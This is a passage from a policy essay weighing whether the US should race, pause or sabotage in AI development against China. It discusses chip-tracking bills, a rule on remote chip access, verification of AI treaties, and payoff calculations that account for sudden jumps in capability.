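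Faster frontier development does badly on cost, threat and reversibility. A company can delay its next model, but it can't take back a method that has already spread. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a US government project to win the race would carry a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, though it expects such a project to limit misuse by terrorists. It also lists "How can the US lead in AI capabilities be measured?" among its unanswered research questions, which is a problem for any strategy meant to keep a lead. Speeding up could still be right if solid evidence, rather than mere plausibility, put the chance of a dangerous secret programme above the threshold.

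Sabotage needs the strongest evidence, because if the suspicion is false, the government has attacked a country that was doing nothing dangerous and can't undo the attack.

### Measures that would shrink the uncertainty

By early December 2026 Washington had made real progress on tracking chips, while its talks with Beijing had produced mostly promises.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where advanced AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three methods: inspecting the buyer's site, having companies attest to the location, or having each chip answer a signal from a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast enough reply would prove that the chip was near the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the requirements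 "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment and, according to Foster, never put anything in writing.

Congressional leaders agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The other two chip bills are controls that would add little information. One would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the other would make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Tracking would miss chips already smuggled, but those will matter less each year as they age.

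A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers rented chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The secret run of 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example would use more than 130 times that amount, and splitting it between sites wouldn't avoid the limit, because linked data centres count together.

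The rule also expects suppliers to record whether a data centre's customers are Chinese-owned. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A Chinese company could still hide behind a foreign front company, and one that can no longer rent openly may turn to smugglers, so the rule may make some compute harder to detect and some easier.

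Inspections of the data centres themselves are much further off. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate how well governments could check different kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious work:

| Agreement | Checkable now? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
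| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The ratings are based on the worst-case assumptions that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that methods improve quickly, that spies and armies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. Assuming the worst is justified here because it requires only some extra engineering and threatens nobody.

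Under one proposal for data centres, governments would install special-purpose devices to check what the chips are doing and build a data centre that both sides have inspected. That centre would run the checks without showing either side the other's secrets.

Outside evaluators could report on a company's unreleased models, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but they can't find a programme run elsewhere. The closest Washington and Beijing have come to sharing evaluators is a plan to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release, which Bessent described in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

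That exchange is part of a US-China dialogue on AI. The two governments agreed to the dialogue in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and formally announced it in September along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, where Beijing writes "AI". In mid-November, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that Bessent had not said whether the incident channel was working yet.

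A channel like this would mainly help clear up false alarms. In the earlier example of two governments watching each other's projects, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years was 64%. If calls cleared up four out of five false alarms, the chance of at least one remaining would fall to about 18%. The calls wouldn't expose a real secret programme, because a government hiding one would use the channel to deny it.

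Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, without giving details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement after the talks mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI weapons as the hardest kind to check, so this agreement would do little to reassure a suspicious planner even if both leaders meant it.

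### If verification fails or progress jumps

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that all this will work in time. Five years is about nine times as long as America's present lead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describes six ways to check compliance. Three rely on chips and attached devices, and the paper concludes that a determined state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The other three depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying), and governments could start on them soon. A treaty without good checks can also make matters worse, as the biological weapons treaty did when the Soviets used it as cover.

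If catching a cheater in time restores the payoff of pausing to 50, and missing one leaves it at 20, the value of 45 used above requires an 83% chance of catching a cheater. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 50% chance of catching a cheater, together they would succeed 87.5% of the time. If the same concealment defeated all three, the chance would be only 50%, and pausing alone would be worth 35. The tolerable chance of secret racing would then be 40%, still well above the original 25%.

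This argument depends on probabilities, though. A planner who uses minimax regret and refuses to assign a probability to detection has to consider the case where the cheater escapes. The regret from pausing then goes back to 30, and minimax regret again favors racing.

Inspections could also leak secrets, since a device that intercepts the data passing between chips could reveal the model itself. China already gains time by copying American work, so a careless inspection could shrink the American lead it was meant to make safe. The RAND paper also warns that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. Checks that report only whether a rule was kept would reduce the leaks, but researchers have yet to build and test much of the technology these checks require.

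The hardest objection is that AI progress may jump. If AI systems start improving their successors very quickly, a cheater might go from slightly ahead to unbeatable before others can notice and respond. Suppose a cheating rival has a 50% chance of making such a jump, which would leave a paused country with nothing. The value of pausing alone then drops from 45 to 22.5, and the tolerable chance of secret racing drops from 67% to 27%.

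That calculation assumes racing would have protected the country. If the rival's jump would beat a racing country just as badly, racing against it is worth only 25, and the tolerable chance rises to 80%. So a possible jump is a reason to race only to the extent that racing would stop the rival from getting there first or let one's own side get there safely. People who raise this objection seldom estimate how far racing would do either.

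A government that fears a jump can also shorten its response time without racing. It can keep its chips and research teams together during a slowdown and let companies hold a stronger tested model in reserve. The rival can't see what that model can do and may assume the worst, so the reserve is much safer if an outside evaluator can confirm to both governments that the model is still in reserve.
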